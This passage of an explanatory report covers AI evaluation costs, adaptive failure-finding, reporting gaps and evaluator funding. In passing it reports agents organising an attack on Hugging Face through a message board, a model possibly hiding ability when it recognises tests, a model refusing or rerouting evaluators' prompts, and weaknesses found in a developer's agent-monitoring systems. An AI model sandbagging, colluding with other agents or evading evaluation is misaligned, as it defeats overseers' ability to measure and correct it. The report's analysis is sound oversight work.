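Each scenario received an impact score before testing. The score is 5 if the task involves an irreversible action, 4 if it changes a booking and involves payment or confirmation, 3 for other changes, and 1 if the agent only looks something up. Finding a failure earns points equal to the scenario's score, and the aim is to collect as many points as possible from a fixed number of trials.

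The program chooses scenarios by *Thompson sampling*, a method from 1933 for dividing trials among options whose value is uncertain. It represents the uncertainty about each scenario's failure rate with a *beta distribution*, written Beta(*α*, *β*), whose average is *α*/(*α* + *β*). Every scenario starts at Beta(1, 1), which treats all failure rates as equally likely. Before each trial, the program draws a random failure rate from each scenario's distribution, multiplies it by that scenario's impact score and runs the scenario with the highest result.

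Suppose the method draws a failure rate of 30% for a cancellation with an impact of 5 and 90% for a flight lookup with an impact of 1. Multiplying each rate by its impact gives 1.5 and 0.9, so the method runs the cancellation. If the agent fails, *α* rises by one, the distribution becomes Beta(2, 1) and the average rises from 50% to 67%. If the agent passes, *β* rises by one instead and the average falls to 33%. The method gradually stops choosing scenarios that the agent keeps passing, but it still occasionally runs those with few results because their draws vary widely.

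The full method also uses similarities between scenarios. After each trial, it fits an equation that predicts failure from 17 features, such as whether the scenario involves a payment, and gives this prediction the weight of two trials. If the equation predicts an 80% failure rate for a scenario that hasn't run yet, the scenario starts at Beta(2.6, 1.4), which has a mean failure rate of 65%.

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury recorded 824 trials in advance and had each method draw from the recordings instead of running new conversations. They repeated this 30 times in different random orders, and the table shows the average number of points. Uniform testing takes the scenarios in turn. The simple rule picks a scenario at random one time in ten, and otherwise picks the one with the highest impact times observed failure rate.

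| Trials | Uniform | Simple rule | Thompson sampling | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 62.2 | 205.3 | 215.4 | 250.0 |
| 100 | 124.1 | 382.1 | 374.7 | 470.0 |
| 300 | 372.3 | 830.1 | 906.2 | 1,006.0 |
| 700 | 858.0 | 1,056.2 | 1,053.6 | 1,057.0 |

Thompson sampling collected 3.5 times as many points as uniform testing with 50 trials, but only 1.2 times as many with 700, because by then any method has used most of the recordings. Much of the early gain came from avoiding the 24 scenarios that never failed, which took up 34% of the uniform trials but only 3% of the adaptive ones. The simple rule did almost as well as Thompson sampling with 50 trials and slightly better with 100, so a team with a small budget could use a spreadsheet to allocate its trials.

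### Problems with the points

The adaptive method's main weakness is that a scenario earns points every time it fails. Judging by the cost figures, the 50 adaptive trials included about 44 failures and the 50 uniform trials about 22. Uniform testing ran 50 different scenarios once each, so its 22 failures came from 22 different scenarios. The 44 adaptive failures may have come from fewer, because the adaptive method returns to scenarios that have failed. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that more failures don't necessarily mean more variety. A team that pays for distinct findings should set a scenario's impact to zero once someone has confirmed its failure.

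Faulty tests make this worse. Kirgis and colleagues found faults in half of the original airline tasks, which Maji and Ghose Chowdhury used unchanged. A task with a wrong expected answer may fail every time, so Thompson sampling would be very likely to keep selecting it. Someone should therefore read a scenario's first failure before paying to run it again.

The impact scores are also a matter of judgement. A lookup scores 1 even if a failure would reveal another passenger's details. The scores are based on features of the instructions and of a correct agent's actions, so the test where the customer demands a forbidden cancellation could score low, because a correct agent changes nothing. It would be better to score each test by the worst thing the agent could do.

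All the trials used GPT-4o, an older model that failed more than 40% of the time. A newer agent might fail one conversation in 1,000, in which case 50 trials would probably include no failures to learn from. The program would then choose scenarios mostly by their impact scores.

Adaptive results also exaggerate the failure rate. About 87% of the adaptive trials failed, twice the share in the uniform ones. A tester can correct for this by weighting each result:

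$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{u_t}{q_t}F_t$$

Here *Fₜ* is 1 if trial *t* failed and 0 if it passed, *uₜ* is how often the trial's scenario occurs in real use, and *qₜ* is the probability that the program would choose that scenario. If a scenario makes up 2% of real requests but had a 20% chance of selection, each of its failures counts as a tenth of a failure. This works only if every scenario that occurs in real use always has some chance of selection, and a few results with very large weights can make the estimate unstable. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury recommend a simpler approach, with separate budgets for finding failures and for estimating reliability.

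### More tasks or more repeats

For estimating an average failure rate, new tasks are better than repeats if both cost the same. Repeats can be worthwhile when tasks are expensive to write. If a new task costs *g*, running and grading it once costs *e* + *k*, and results on the same task have a correlation of *ρ*, the best number of runs per task is

$$r^* = \sqrt{\frac{g}{e+k}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

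Suppose a hand-written task costs $40, each run costs $5 including grading, and the correlation is 0.5. The formula gives 2.8, or about three runs per task. For $9,000, a team can run 200 tasks once each or 163 tasks three times each. The second option is equivalent to about 245 independent tests. If a simulator writes tasks for $0.50 each and each run costs $1.50, the formula gives less than one, so the team should run each task once.

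The same reasoning applies to anything else that varies between tests. HELM ran each example with three different prompts. Perlitz and colleagues found that choosing one prompt at random for each example would have given equally reliable results with less than half the compute.

Repeated runs are necessary when the question is about a particular task or about an agent's consistency. For example, if an agent must never issue a refund twice, testing it on a hundred other scenarios can't replace running the refund scenario many times.

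### Sharing results

The least expensive option is to reuse results that somebody else has already paid for. Hugging Face describes a developer, a university group, an auditor and a journalist each paying to test the same models on the same benchmarks, because the earlier results were available only as a single score. It argues that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods for shrinking benchmarks combined. That seems too strong, since using every result twice would halve the cost, and the medium-difficulty filter saves about as much. But sharing results loses no information, and the methods that rely on past results can't work unless those results are shared.

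In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) created a common format and a public collection for evaluation results. By May 2026, the collection held more than 200,000 results, which they estimate would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to reproduce. Many are hard to reuse because important details are missing. For 98% of them, nobody recorded which service ran the model. Such details can affect scores, as when one model scored 63.7 on MMLU with one testing program and 48.8 with another.

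A tester who wants others to reuse a run should publish a table with one row per agent and task, giving the model, scaffold, date and outcome, as *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* recommends. Adding the settings, token cap, cost and full logs would make the table more useful. If the tests are secret, the tester can publish the outcomes by task number without releasing the tasks.

### A plan for $10,000

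Suppose the airline wants to know how often its agent fails and which failures to fix first. It already has a simulator and records of customer requests, so the $10,000 doesn't have to cover those. All prices below are invented, and most come from the earlier examples.

| Purpose | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random conversations | 1,500 at $1.50 | $2,250 |
| Directed conversations | 800 at $2.50 | $2,000 |
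| Model judge for all conversations | 2,300 at $0.50 | $1,150 |
| Experts checking conversations that passed | 240 at $8.33 (five minutes each) | $2,000 |
| Sorting failures and removing repeats | 220 at $5 | $1,100 |
| Investigating distinct failures | 30 at $50 | $1,500 |
| Total | | $10,000 |

Before spending anything, the team looks for published results on the underlying model, which may show the model's weaknesses. The team also decides which failures count as serious and sets the size of the random sample.

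The team starts with 1,500 random conversations, with each type of request as common as it is among customers. If 5% fail, the team knows the failure rate to within about 1.1 percentage points. If none has a serious failure, the zero-failure rule puts the rate of serious failures below 1 in 500, provided the grader doesn't miss any.

The experts therefore spend their 20 hours checking random conversations that the judge passed. Sorting the failures identifies the judge's false alarms. If the experts find no missed failures among 240 conversations, the team can be 95% confident that the judge overlooked failures in fewer than 1.25% of the passes. Halving the number of checks would raise this limit to 2.5% and save $1,000. That would pay for 500 more random conversations, but they would reduce the sampling error only from 1.1 to 1.0 points.

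The directed search starts with 14 conversations in each of the 20 situations where a mistake would do the most harm. That is usually enough to see at least one failure in a situation where failures occur 20% of the time. A test agent can use the other 520 conversations to explore, in batches of about 100. After each batch, the team shifts the next one towards situations with high impact and few results, and stops testing those with a confirmed failure. The team leaves the results of the directed search out of the overall failure rate.

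If 15% of the directed conversations fail, the two searches produce about 195 failures, which leaves room for 25 false alarms. The plan assumes the failures reflect about 30 distinct problems. If there are more, the team investigates the most harmful first. It shouldn't spend this reserve on extra tests, which would mostly add failures that nobody has time to understand.

The right split depends on the airline's purpose. If it only needs a failure rate, the $2,400 for running and judging directed conversations would pay for 1,200 more random ones and reduce the sampling error to about 0.8 points. If it only wants to find problems to fix, 300 random conversations are probably enough to show where to look, and most of the money saved can go to directed tests and investigations.

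## What goes untested because of cost

The airline's plan leaves out any tests that $10,000 doesn't cover. Published evaluations of AI models also have gaps, but cost is only one possible reason for them. There may be no valid test, the developer may expect an unwelcome result or refuse access to outsiders, or the law may not require the test.

The broadest evidence on such gaps concerns social impacts. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model and 248 later sources, 211 of which were produced entirely by outsiders. They scored each report from 0 to 3 on seven topics. A 0 means the report has nothing on the topic, a 1 means it mentions the topic vaguely, a 2 means it gives a concrete result with little explanation, and a 3 means it gives enough detail to interpret the result.

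The yearly figures below are calculated from the study's quarterly averages for release reports. They cover 17 models for 2022 and 47 for the first three quarters of 2025.

| Topic | Release reports that omit it | Average score, 2022 | Average score, 2025 | Outsiders' results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1,388 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 164 |
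| Environmental costs | 59% | 1.7 | 0.2 | 154 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65% | 0.9 | 0.7 | 386 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 465 |
| Privacy | 83% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 162 |
| Working conditions of data workers and moderators | 92% | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |

Some of the decline may come from a changing mix of developers, but individual companies also reported less. Meta described its bias tests well for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its latest release. Reporting on bias recovered somewhat in the third quarter of 2025.

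Developers' release reports scored 0.77 on average, and outside studies scored 2.64. This comparison exaggerates the difference because a release report gets a zero for every topic it omits, while an outside study is in the data only if it evaluated one of the topics. The scores also measure only what developers published, which may be less than they tested.

### The reasons developers gave

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people, five at for-profit companies and the rest at nonprofits, universities and a civil-society group. Several mentioned resources. One said that nonprofits lack the staff for this work, and another called designing new methods "incredibly time consuming".

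Most of the other reasons had little to do with cost. An interviewee at a company said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said the company downplays bias in the current political climate. Another interviewee said companies don't report their environmental impact because they don't want to look bad. Sensitive content gets more attention because it is easier to measure and because offensive output can damage a company's reputation.

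The interviews are limited evidence because ten people can't represent the industry, and the interviewers showed them charts of the trends before asking for explanations. But the scores also suggest that cost is a minor factor. University projects averaged 0.77 and companies 0.56, although there were only eight university models. Google averaged 1.30, while all three models from xAI, which is also well-funded, scored 0 on all seven topics.

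Running a simple test is also cheap. If each of 10,000 bias questions takes 300 input tokens and 200 output tokens, running the whole set costs about $65 at Claude Opus 4.7's prices. Building a good set costs far more, but many good sets already exist. Reporting the energy used in training requires no test, and developers used to do it more often, so cost is a poor explanation for the steep decline in environmental reporting.

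### Deadlines before a release

Delaying a release for an evaluation can cost a developer much more than the evaluation itself. Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $1 million a day. A four-week delay would cost $28 million, even if the evaluation cost only $50,000. Testing during training or other launch preparations avoids some of the delay, but the developer then risks testing a model that differs from the one it releases. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), for example, states that all its evaluations used a "near-final release checkpoint", a saved version from shortly before the end of training.

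Outside evaluators often get little time. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, had access to two early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026, a period with six weekdays. It found strong performance throughout but called the results of its agent tasks "less conclusive". According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires at least 20 business days for most model evaluations. With short access, evaluators can find obvious weaknesses through basic prompting but can't develop thorough tests.

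Developers also shorten or skip tests. Anthropic ran a "streamlined" welfare assessment of Claude Sonnet 5. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, the system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a forum post, argues that Pro was probably the most capable model available at the time. OpenAI may have tested Pro privately, so the missing results don't show that OpenAI saved money.

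Relying on earlier tests can be a sensible way to save money. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argues that the model shows no new worrying tendencies and is no more capable overall than Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. Establishing both points requires some new testing, but not a complete repeat of the earlier work.

### Long tasks and other languages

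The evidence that cost is the main obstacle is strongest for long tasks. METR says its limited capacity forces it to skip some models, and in May 2026 it had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. It runs each task six times. Staff time is probably scarcer than compute, since at least one developer has given METR free credits.

METR also doesn't report the length of task that models complete 99% of the time, which would matter to a company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised. Measuring it accurately would take many more tasks, and very short ones, which are harder to design and to time people on. Even the 50% horizons are imprecise. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the error ranges for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Sonnet came out 15 months later and was clearly more capable.

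Most of the cost of testing in other languages is labour rather than compute. As calculated earlier, detecting a gap of three percentage points takes about 1,050 questions if results differ on 12% of them, so comparing English with 20 other languages would take 21,000 translations. If a bilingual expert earning $60 an hour needs five minutes to check each one, the checking costs $105,000, while running the questions costs less than $200 at the price of the bias questions above. Ten developers could share the translations for $10,500 each. An academic told Reuel and colleagues that evaluation resources are poorer for some regions, and outsiders mostly study American and Chinese models.

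### Groups of agents

Testing groups of agents costs more because agents that exchange messages influence one another, so the whole group counts as one test. At the earlier average of $1.84 per rollout, one trial with 1,200 agents costs about $2,200. Ruling out a group failure that occurs in 1% of trials takes 299 trials without a failure, or about $660,000. With groups of ten, the same number of trials costs about $5,500. If every agent reads all the others' messages, the cost per agent also rises with group size, because the total amount of text read grows with the square of the number of agents.

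Testing small groups of agents is therefore affordable, so cost doesn't explain why a report would leave it out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes tests of unintended communication between agents. It came out less than two months after OpenAI's agents had organised the attack on Hugging Face over a message board. The timing suggests that the incident drew attention to the problem, though OpenAI may have run similar tests before.

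### Models used inside the company

A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) argues that periodically assessing a whole company is much more promising for risks from misaligned models than the current practice of assessing one model at its release. The section on internal use takes up less than one of the GPT-6 Astra card's more than 70 pages.

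Access is the main obstacle here for outsiders, whatever their budget. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that evaluators work inside a company, and lists what both sides would have to agree on first, such as which systems the evaluators may examine, for how long, and how they disclose their findings. In September, OpenAI said it would let outside groups assess models during training, but according to Constantin's *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (2026), the company named no partner and set no terms of access.

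The law requires little so far. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's emergency office a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries give the state some information but do not by themselves give outsiders access to the models.

### Testing again after an update

Developers do retest some updates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety report on an October update, covers topics including attempts to bypass safeguards, health advice and deception. But a model's behaviour can also change without a new report. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes regular tests with 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless. In early November, the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered jumped from about 37%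 to 57%.

If each answer takes 1,000 tokens, running these prompts once costs about $14 at Opus 4.7's prices, so testing a model every day for a year would cost about $5,000 before grading. Cost hardly explains why anyone would skip such a test, though it better explains not repeating METR's evaluation after every update, since that evaluation takes at least a week or two.

### Telling the explanations apart

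Each explanation predicts something different about when a gap should appear and what should close it.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Cost | Coverage rises with developers' budgets, or soon after tests get cheaper or someone else pays |
| No valid test | Wealthy developers and outsiders all omit the topic, then cover it once a good test exists |
| No access | Outsiders test models with open weights but not similar closed ones |
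| Unwelcome result | Internal records show tests that the developer ran but didn't publish |
| No legal duty | Coverage rises when a law takes effect, mainly at companies it applies to |

The explanation that developers withhold unwelcome results fits environmental reporting best, although Reuel and colleagues had no internal records to confirm it. The lack of reporting on data workers' conditions looks more like a problem of access and method, because outsiders have no results either and depend on developers to disclose who did the work.

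Sometimes it is easy to show that a lack of access, rather than a lack of money, limited testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8. On one programming benchmark, this happened with every prompt.

The explanations can also overlap. A developer may truthfully say that it had no time for a test, but it usually chose the release date itself. The most useful evidence would be a list of the tests it considered, what each would have cost and why it dropped any. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a reporting format that covers part of this by recording whether anyone ran evaluations that went unreported and what limited publication.

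### A checklist for reading an evaluation report

A reader can't see a developer's budget but can check what the report discloses. These questions cover the choices most likely to change a result:

1. **Which version did the evaluator test?** Look for the exact model, its safeguards and any differences from the released product.
2. **How many days of access did the evaluator have?** Count the days with the final version separately.
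3. **How many times did each test run?** A single run hides inconsistency. A "best" score from several runs or settings is too high.
4. **What was the token limit?** A low limit can make a capable agent look weak.
5. **Who chose the tests, and how?** Random samples can support a failure rate, but directed ones usually can't.
6. **How did anyone check the grading?** Look for error rates, expert review or a second version of the test.
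7. **What did the evaluator drop, and why?** This includes tests, failed runs, refusals and languages.

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra shows why the third question matters. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), the scores were "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result from any reasoning setting. If a model is equally good at five settings and each score has a standard error of two points, the highest score will be about 2.3 points too high on average. If performance really differs between settings, the maximum is a fair measure of what the model can do, but a buyer also needs to know which setting produced it and what it cost.

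### The checklist applied to GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published in December, does well on most of these questions. SecureBio tested several variants of the same model, some with full safeguards and some with safeguards removed. It received access on October 26, got updated variants on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the release. It therefore had 15 weekdays for the work, but only six with the updated variants.

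In one test, an early variant of the model without the separate biological filters refused only 2.1% of requests for help evading the screening of DNA orders. SecureBio reported this after four days, and OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused all of them. Variants with the full safeguards refused every request throughout. A report on the early variant alone would have made the model's own safeguards look much weaker than they were after the fix.

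For its main virology test, SecureBio ran each question at least ten times. The model scored about 61% on both this test and a newer version that is harder to pass by taking shortcuts, so shortcuts probably don't explain the score. Virologists also questioned the model by hand. OpenAI suggested ways to get the model's best performance, but SecureBio kept control of its methods. SecureBio also reviewed its work against AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard for transparent independent assessments.

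The knowledge scores leave out questions the model refused. If a model answers 90 of 100 questions and gets 55 right, its score is 61%, not 55%. This is appropriate for measuring what the model knows, but it overstates the help an ordinary user would get. The token limit matters most for the two agent tests. A reader who wants to compare those scores with another evaluator's could look for the limit in SecureBio's full technical report.

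There is strong evidence that OpenAI fixed the refusal problem, but only weak evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra knows more biology than GPT-6 Astra. The newer model gained about three points on the virology tests but did worse on two others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also worries that the model may have hidden some of its ability, since OpenAI found more signs than before that it recognised tests. Running each question ten times or raising the token limit wouldn't reveal hidden ability.

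## Who pays for evaluations now

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces every evaluation that developers cite in 75 public system cards for model releases to the organisation behind it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were the developer's own, and the rest came from outside organisations such as SecureBio. The average card cites almost five internal evaluations and about two external ones.

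There are few outside evaluators, and the same ones appear in several developers' system cards. Some of them get money from a developer they help evaluate. The funding comes mainly from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. The funding behind the system cards was significantly more concentrated than chance would produce. Chance alone would produce some concentration, since if 30 grants came from 15 funders at random, about two funders would make four or more grants each. If one of the actual funders changed its priorities, several evaluators could lose money at once.

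The 68% is a share of evaluations, not of spending. A set of multiple-choice questions and a three-week investigation could each count as one evaluation. If the average internal evaluation cost $20,000 and the average outside one $100,000, outside evaluations would make up 32% of the total number but 70% of the cost. The count also leaves out undisclosed funding and tests that developers ran but didn't cite.

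*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum. It finds that many share donors and former staff, and that some of the wealthy people behind those donors also invest in AI companies. The paper charts these connections, but they don't show how much any evaluator depends on a particular donor.

### What developers pay for

Most of a developer's evaluation spending probably goes on its own staff and compute, since it runs most of the tests itself. Developers rarely publish a total. It would be hard to define because engineers may use the same test to improve a model during training and to judge its safety before release, and because developers aren't billed for tokens from their own models.

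Outsiders usually get to test a model before release because the developer invites or hires them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that the developer controls the terms in both cases.

*Funders*, a page listing the donors and clients of the nonprofit research group Epoch AI, shows some of what AI developers buy. OpenAI hired Epoch AI to develop the FrontierMath benchmark, and in 2026 to audit its data and work on a verifier for a related set of open problems. Google DeepMind and xAI hired it to evaluate models in 2025. Anthropic's only listed project is a small pilot for a new benchmark in 2024. Epoch AI aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that it doesn't accidentally subsidise its clients. The page doesn't give project fees and may omit projects worth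 less than $30,000.

Developers also fund tests that others build. Anthropic started a programme for this in 2024, according to The Stack's *Anthropic dangles funding for AI model risk and capability evaluation tools*. The article said it wasn't clear how Anthropic would share the results with the rest of the industry.

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest a much larger sum in evaluation capacity, at least $1 billion over five years (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Its evaluators will work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, where they will red-team models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards.

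The $1 billion is for building capacity, which could include recruitment, training and tools, and is not simply a fee for testing Anthropic's models. Accenture presumably hopes to recover its own $1 billion from clients. Its shares rose 7% in extended trading after the announcement, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026), so investors seem to expect evaluation to become a good business.

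Accenture is also Anthropic's customer, and Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that it is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better, but neither exists yet, so it will pay Accenture directly. A month later, Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Whether Accenture meets the second condition depends on how large Anthropic's payments are compared with the rest of Accenture's business.

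### What donors pay for

METR takes no money from AI companies. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it also refuses donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. Its listed supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK's AI Security Institute.

METR's income has grown quickly. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million for METR, out of $38 million for a joint project with RAND on evaluating dangerous capabilities. In August 2026, METR reported in its *Updates* that it had received commitments of around $71 million in the previous six months. That would pay for 140 to 250 years of a researcher's time at METR's advertised salaries, before any other costs, but donors may pay the promised money over several years.

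METR takes no money from developers, so its donors pay the staff who test the developers' models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees began working in Anthropic's offices in October 2026. If all six worked there full time on METR's advertised salaries, they would cost its donors $1.7 million to $3.0 million a year. Anthropic supplies equipment, workspace and access to its internal tools. In the cost formula, donors therefore pay for most of the preparation, grading and investigation, while the developer supplies much of what is needed to run the tests.

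Epoch AI gets its money from donations and paid work. Its largest donor by far is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, which gave it $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026. Coefficient Giving's listed grants since June 2022 total $47.8 million, about 96% of the donations for which Epoch AI gives a sum. The true share is somewhat lower, because the list leaves out donations under $70,000 and doesn't state the size of one from Schmidt Sciences.

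Most of Epoch AI's donations are for general support, so they also pay for work other than evaluation, such as research on the growth of AI and its energy use. One grant, of $600,000 in July 2026, is specifically for compute. It would buy about 326,000 rollouts at the earlier average of $1.84 each. UK AISI's hacking tasks are much longer and could cost $266,000 per model with Claude Opus 4.1, so the grant would cover only two models.

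Donations can also be irregular. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* gives the example of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies whether AI companies' safety methods work. Redwood's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. A nonprofit may record a grant for several years' work as revenue in a single year, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that donors had lost interest. Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024, and its assets fell from $12 million to $6.5 million in two years. At its 2024 rate of spending, the remaining assets would last a little over two years.

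An evaluator with income like this needs reserves, because its costs don't fall when donations do. Suppose it spends $3 million a year and expects a large grant every three years. If the next grant arrives a year late, it needs $3 million in reserve to keep its staff. It can hire people on shorter contracts instead, but then it may lose those who know how its test environments work.

### What governments pay for

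Some governments run their own evaluation institutes. The UK government gave £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became UK AISI. In 2024, the US Congress allowed up to $10 million for the institute now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These were starting sums, not current budgets, and both also covered work other than testing models.

Governments also buy advice from outside evaluators. METR has a contract to advise the European AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models. The contract covers methods for assessing whether people could lose control of AI systems, and METR says it provides a small part of its income. Epoch AI lists technical consultations for the AI Office in 2026 and for the UK's technology department in 2024 and 2025. Such contracts help officials decide what to test and how, but may not pay for any tests of particular models.

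Public and private money also mix. UK AISI funds METR, for example, and at least one government unit uses Hawk, a free, open-source platform that METR built for running large evaluations. METR's donors therefore paid for software that a government would otherwise have had to build or buy.

A law can also make developers pay. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire a third party for an independent audit every year. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the audit covers compliance with the law's safety requirements, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The requirement will give auditors regular work, but it doesn't make developers pay for every outside test.

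California took a different approach in September 2026 with a new law, SB 813, which lets organisations apply to the state for recognition as independent verifiers of AI systems. Kalkar and colleagues note that the law doesn't require anyone to use these verifiers. A verifier therefore has to pay for expertise and documented methods before it knows whether it will have any customers. Connecticut has started a pilot in which the state can choose up to five such organisations to assess AI systems.

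### Comparing the published sums

The table puts the main published sums together. General funding for an organisation comes first, because only part of it pays for evaluations.

| Payment | Date | Sum | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments to METR | Six months to August 2026 | about $71 million | Whole organisation | METR |
| Coefficient Giving to Epoch AI | October 2026 | $22.7 million | Whole organisation | Epoch AI |
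| Coefficient Giving to Epoch AI | April 2025 | $8.5 million | Whole organisation | Epoch AI |
| Redwood Research's spending | 2024 | $2.9 million | Whole organisation | *Who Funds the Watchdogs* |
| Audacious Project to METR | 2024 | about $17 million | Evaluation project | METR |
| Coefficient Giving to Epoch AI | July 2026 | $600,000 | Compute | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic's planned investment | Five years from 2026 | at least $1 billion | Evaluation capacity | Anthropic |
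| Accenture's planned investment | Five years from 2026 | at least $1 billion | Evaluation capacity | Anthropic |

These sums shouldn't be added up, because some are spending, others are promises, and they cover different periods. Anthropic's plan averages at least $200 million a year. If METR received its $71 million in commitments over three years, that would be about $24 million a year, roughly an eighth as much. But METR already has the staff and methods to test frontier models, while part of Anthropic's money will go towards building that capacity at Accenture.

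$200 million a year would be 2% of revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion a year and 0.4% for one that earns $50 billion. Neither percentage shows whether the developer tests enough, because the number of tests needed to support a claim doesn't depend on revenue. A small developer with a dangerous model may need to spend a much larger share.

### What free tokens are worth

An evaluator that refuses a developer's money can still rely on the developer's help. METR has received access and tokens from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It uses "significant free tokens" for evaluations, other research and engineering, so the tokens support more than tests of the donors' own models.

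Free tokens from a developer don't appear in a simple list of donations. Suppose an evaluator gets $5 million from foundations and free tokens worth $2 million from one developer. The developer provides none of the evaluator's cash but 29% of its total resources. Readers need both figures to judge how much the evaluator depends on the developer.

It is hard to put a price on the free tokens. One of the few figures available comes from the theft of about $600,000 in free credits from METR, which shows that a single key to free tokens can be worth as much as Epoch AI's whole compute grant. The figure doesn't measure how many tokens METR itself uses.

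The list price also overstates what the gift costs the developer. If running the model costs 40% of the list price, $600,000 in tokens costs the developer $240,000, or less if its processors would otherwise have been idle. The gift may also be worth less than $600,000 to the evaluator. With its own money, the evaluator might have bought only $150,000 worth of tokens, for the most useful runs.

Free tokens can also change the design of a test. In the earlier example of dividing a budget, a new task cost $40, each run cost $5, and the best number of runs per task was about three. If $4 of the $5 is for tokens and a developer provides them free, each run costs the evaluator $1 and the best number rises to about six. The results are more precise, but a team that pays list price may not be able to afford to repeat the evaluation.

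A well-funded evaluator could probably manage if a developer stopped providing tokens. Testing ten models a year on UK AISI's hacking tasks would cost at most about $2.7 million at Opus 4.1's 2025 price. METR's new funding commitments could cover that for years, but would leave less for staff. Losing the tokens could end the project for a university group with a budget of $500,000.

### Access that money can't buy

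Access to a developer's systems is often worth more than tokens, and an evaluator can't buy it elsewhere. METR's security rules, for example, protect access to unreleased models, models without their usual safeguards, and the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which users don't normally see). METR also handles confidential information about how companies design and train models, when they plan to release them, and what has gone wrong internally.

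The table shows what an evaluator would lose if a developer withdrew each kind of help.

| What the developer provides | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Tokens for a released model | The evaluator pays the list price or runs fewer tests |
| Early access | Testing starts after release, too late to affect the decision |
| A version without safeguards | Refusals can hide what the model is able to do |
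| Hidden reasoning | The evaluator sees what the model did but less of why |
| Internal systems and staff | The evaluator can't test the company's monitoring or check its account of how it uses models |

Much of METR's work would be impossible without such access. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how the companies used them. In October, METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's systems for monitoring its own agents. A METR employee ran the test with a colleague from Redwood Research, and they found several new weaknesses. Eight of the 13 entries on METR's list of updates from March to early November 2026 were tests or reviews that relied on a developer's cooperation.

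Developers set conditions in return. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, state that Anthropic had made redactions, and disclose whether its findings depended on the missing material, but readers couldn't check much of its reasoning.

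An evaluator that works with several developers can keep operating if one of them ends its access, but the others can't give it access to that developer's model. The evaluator may have spent months building tests around that developer's internal systems, and those tests may not work anywhere else. A contract could reduce this risk by guaranteeing access for a fixed period and letting the evaluator say publicly if the developer ends it early.

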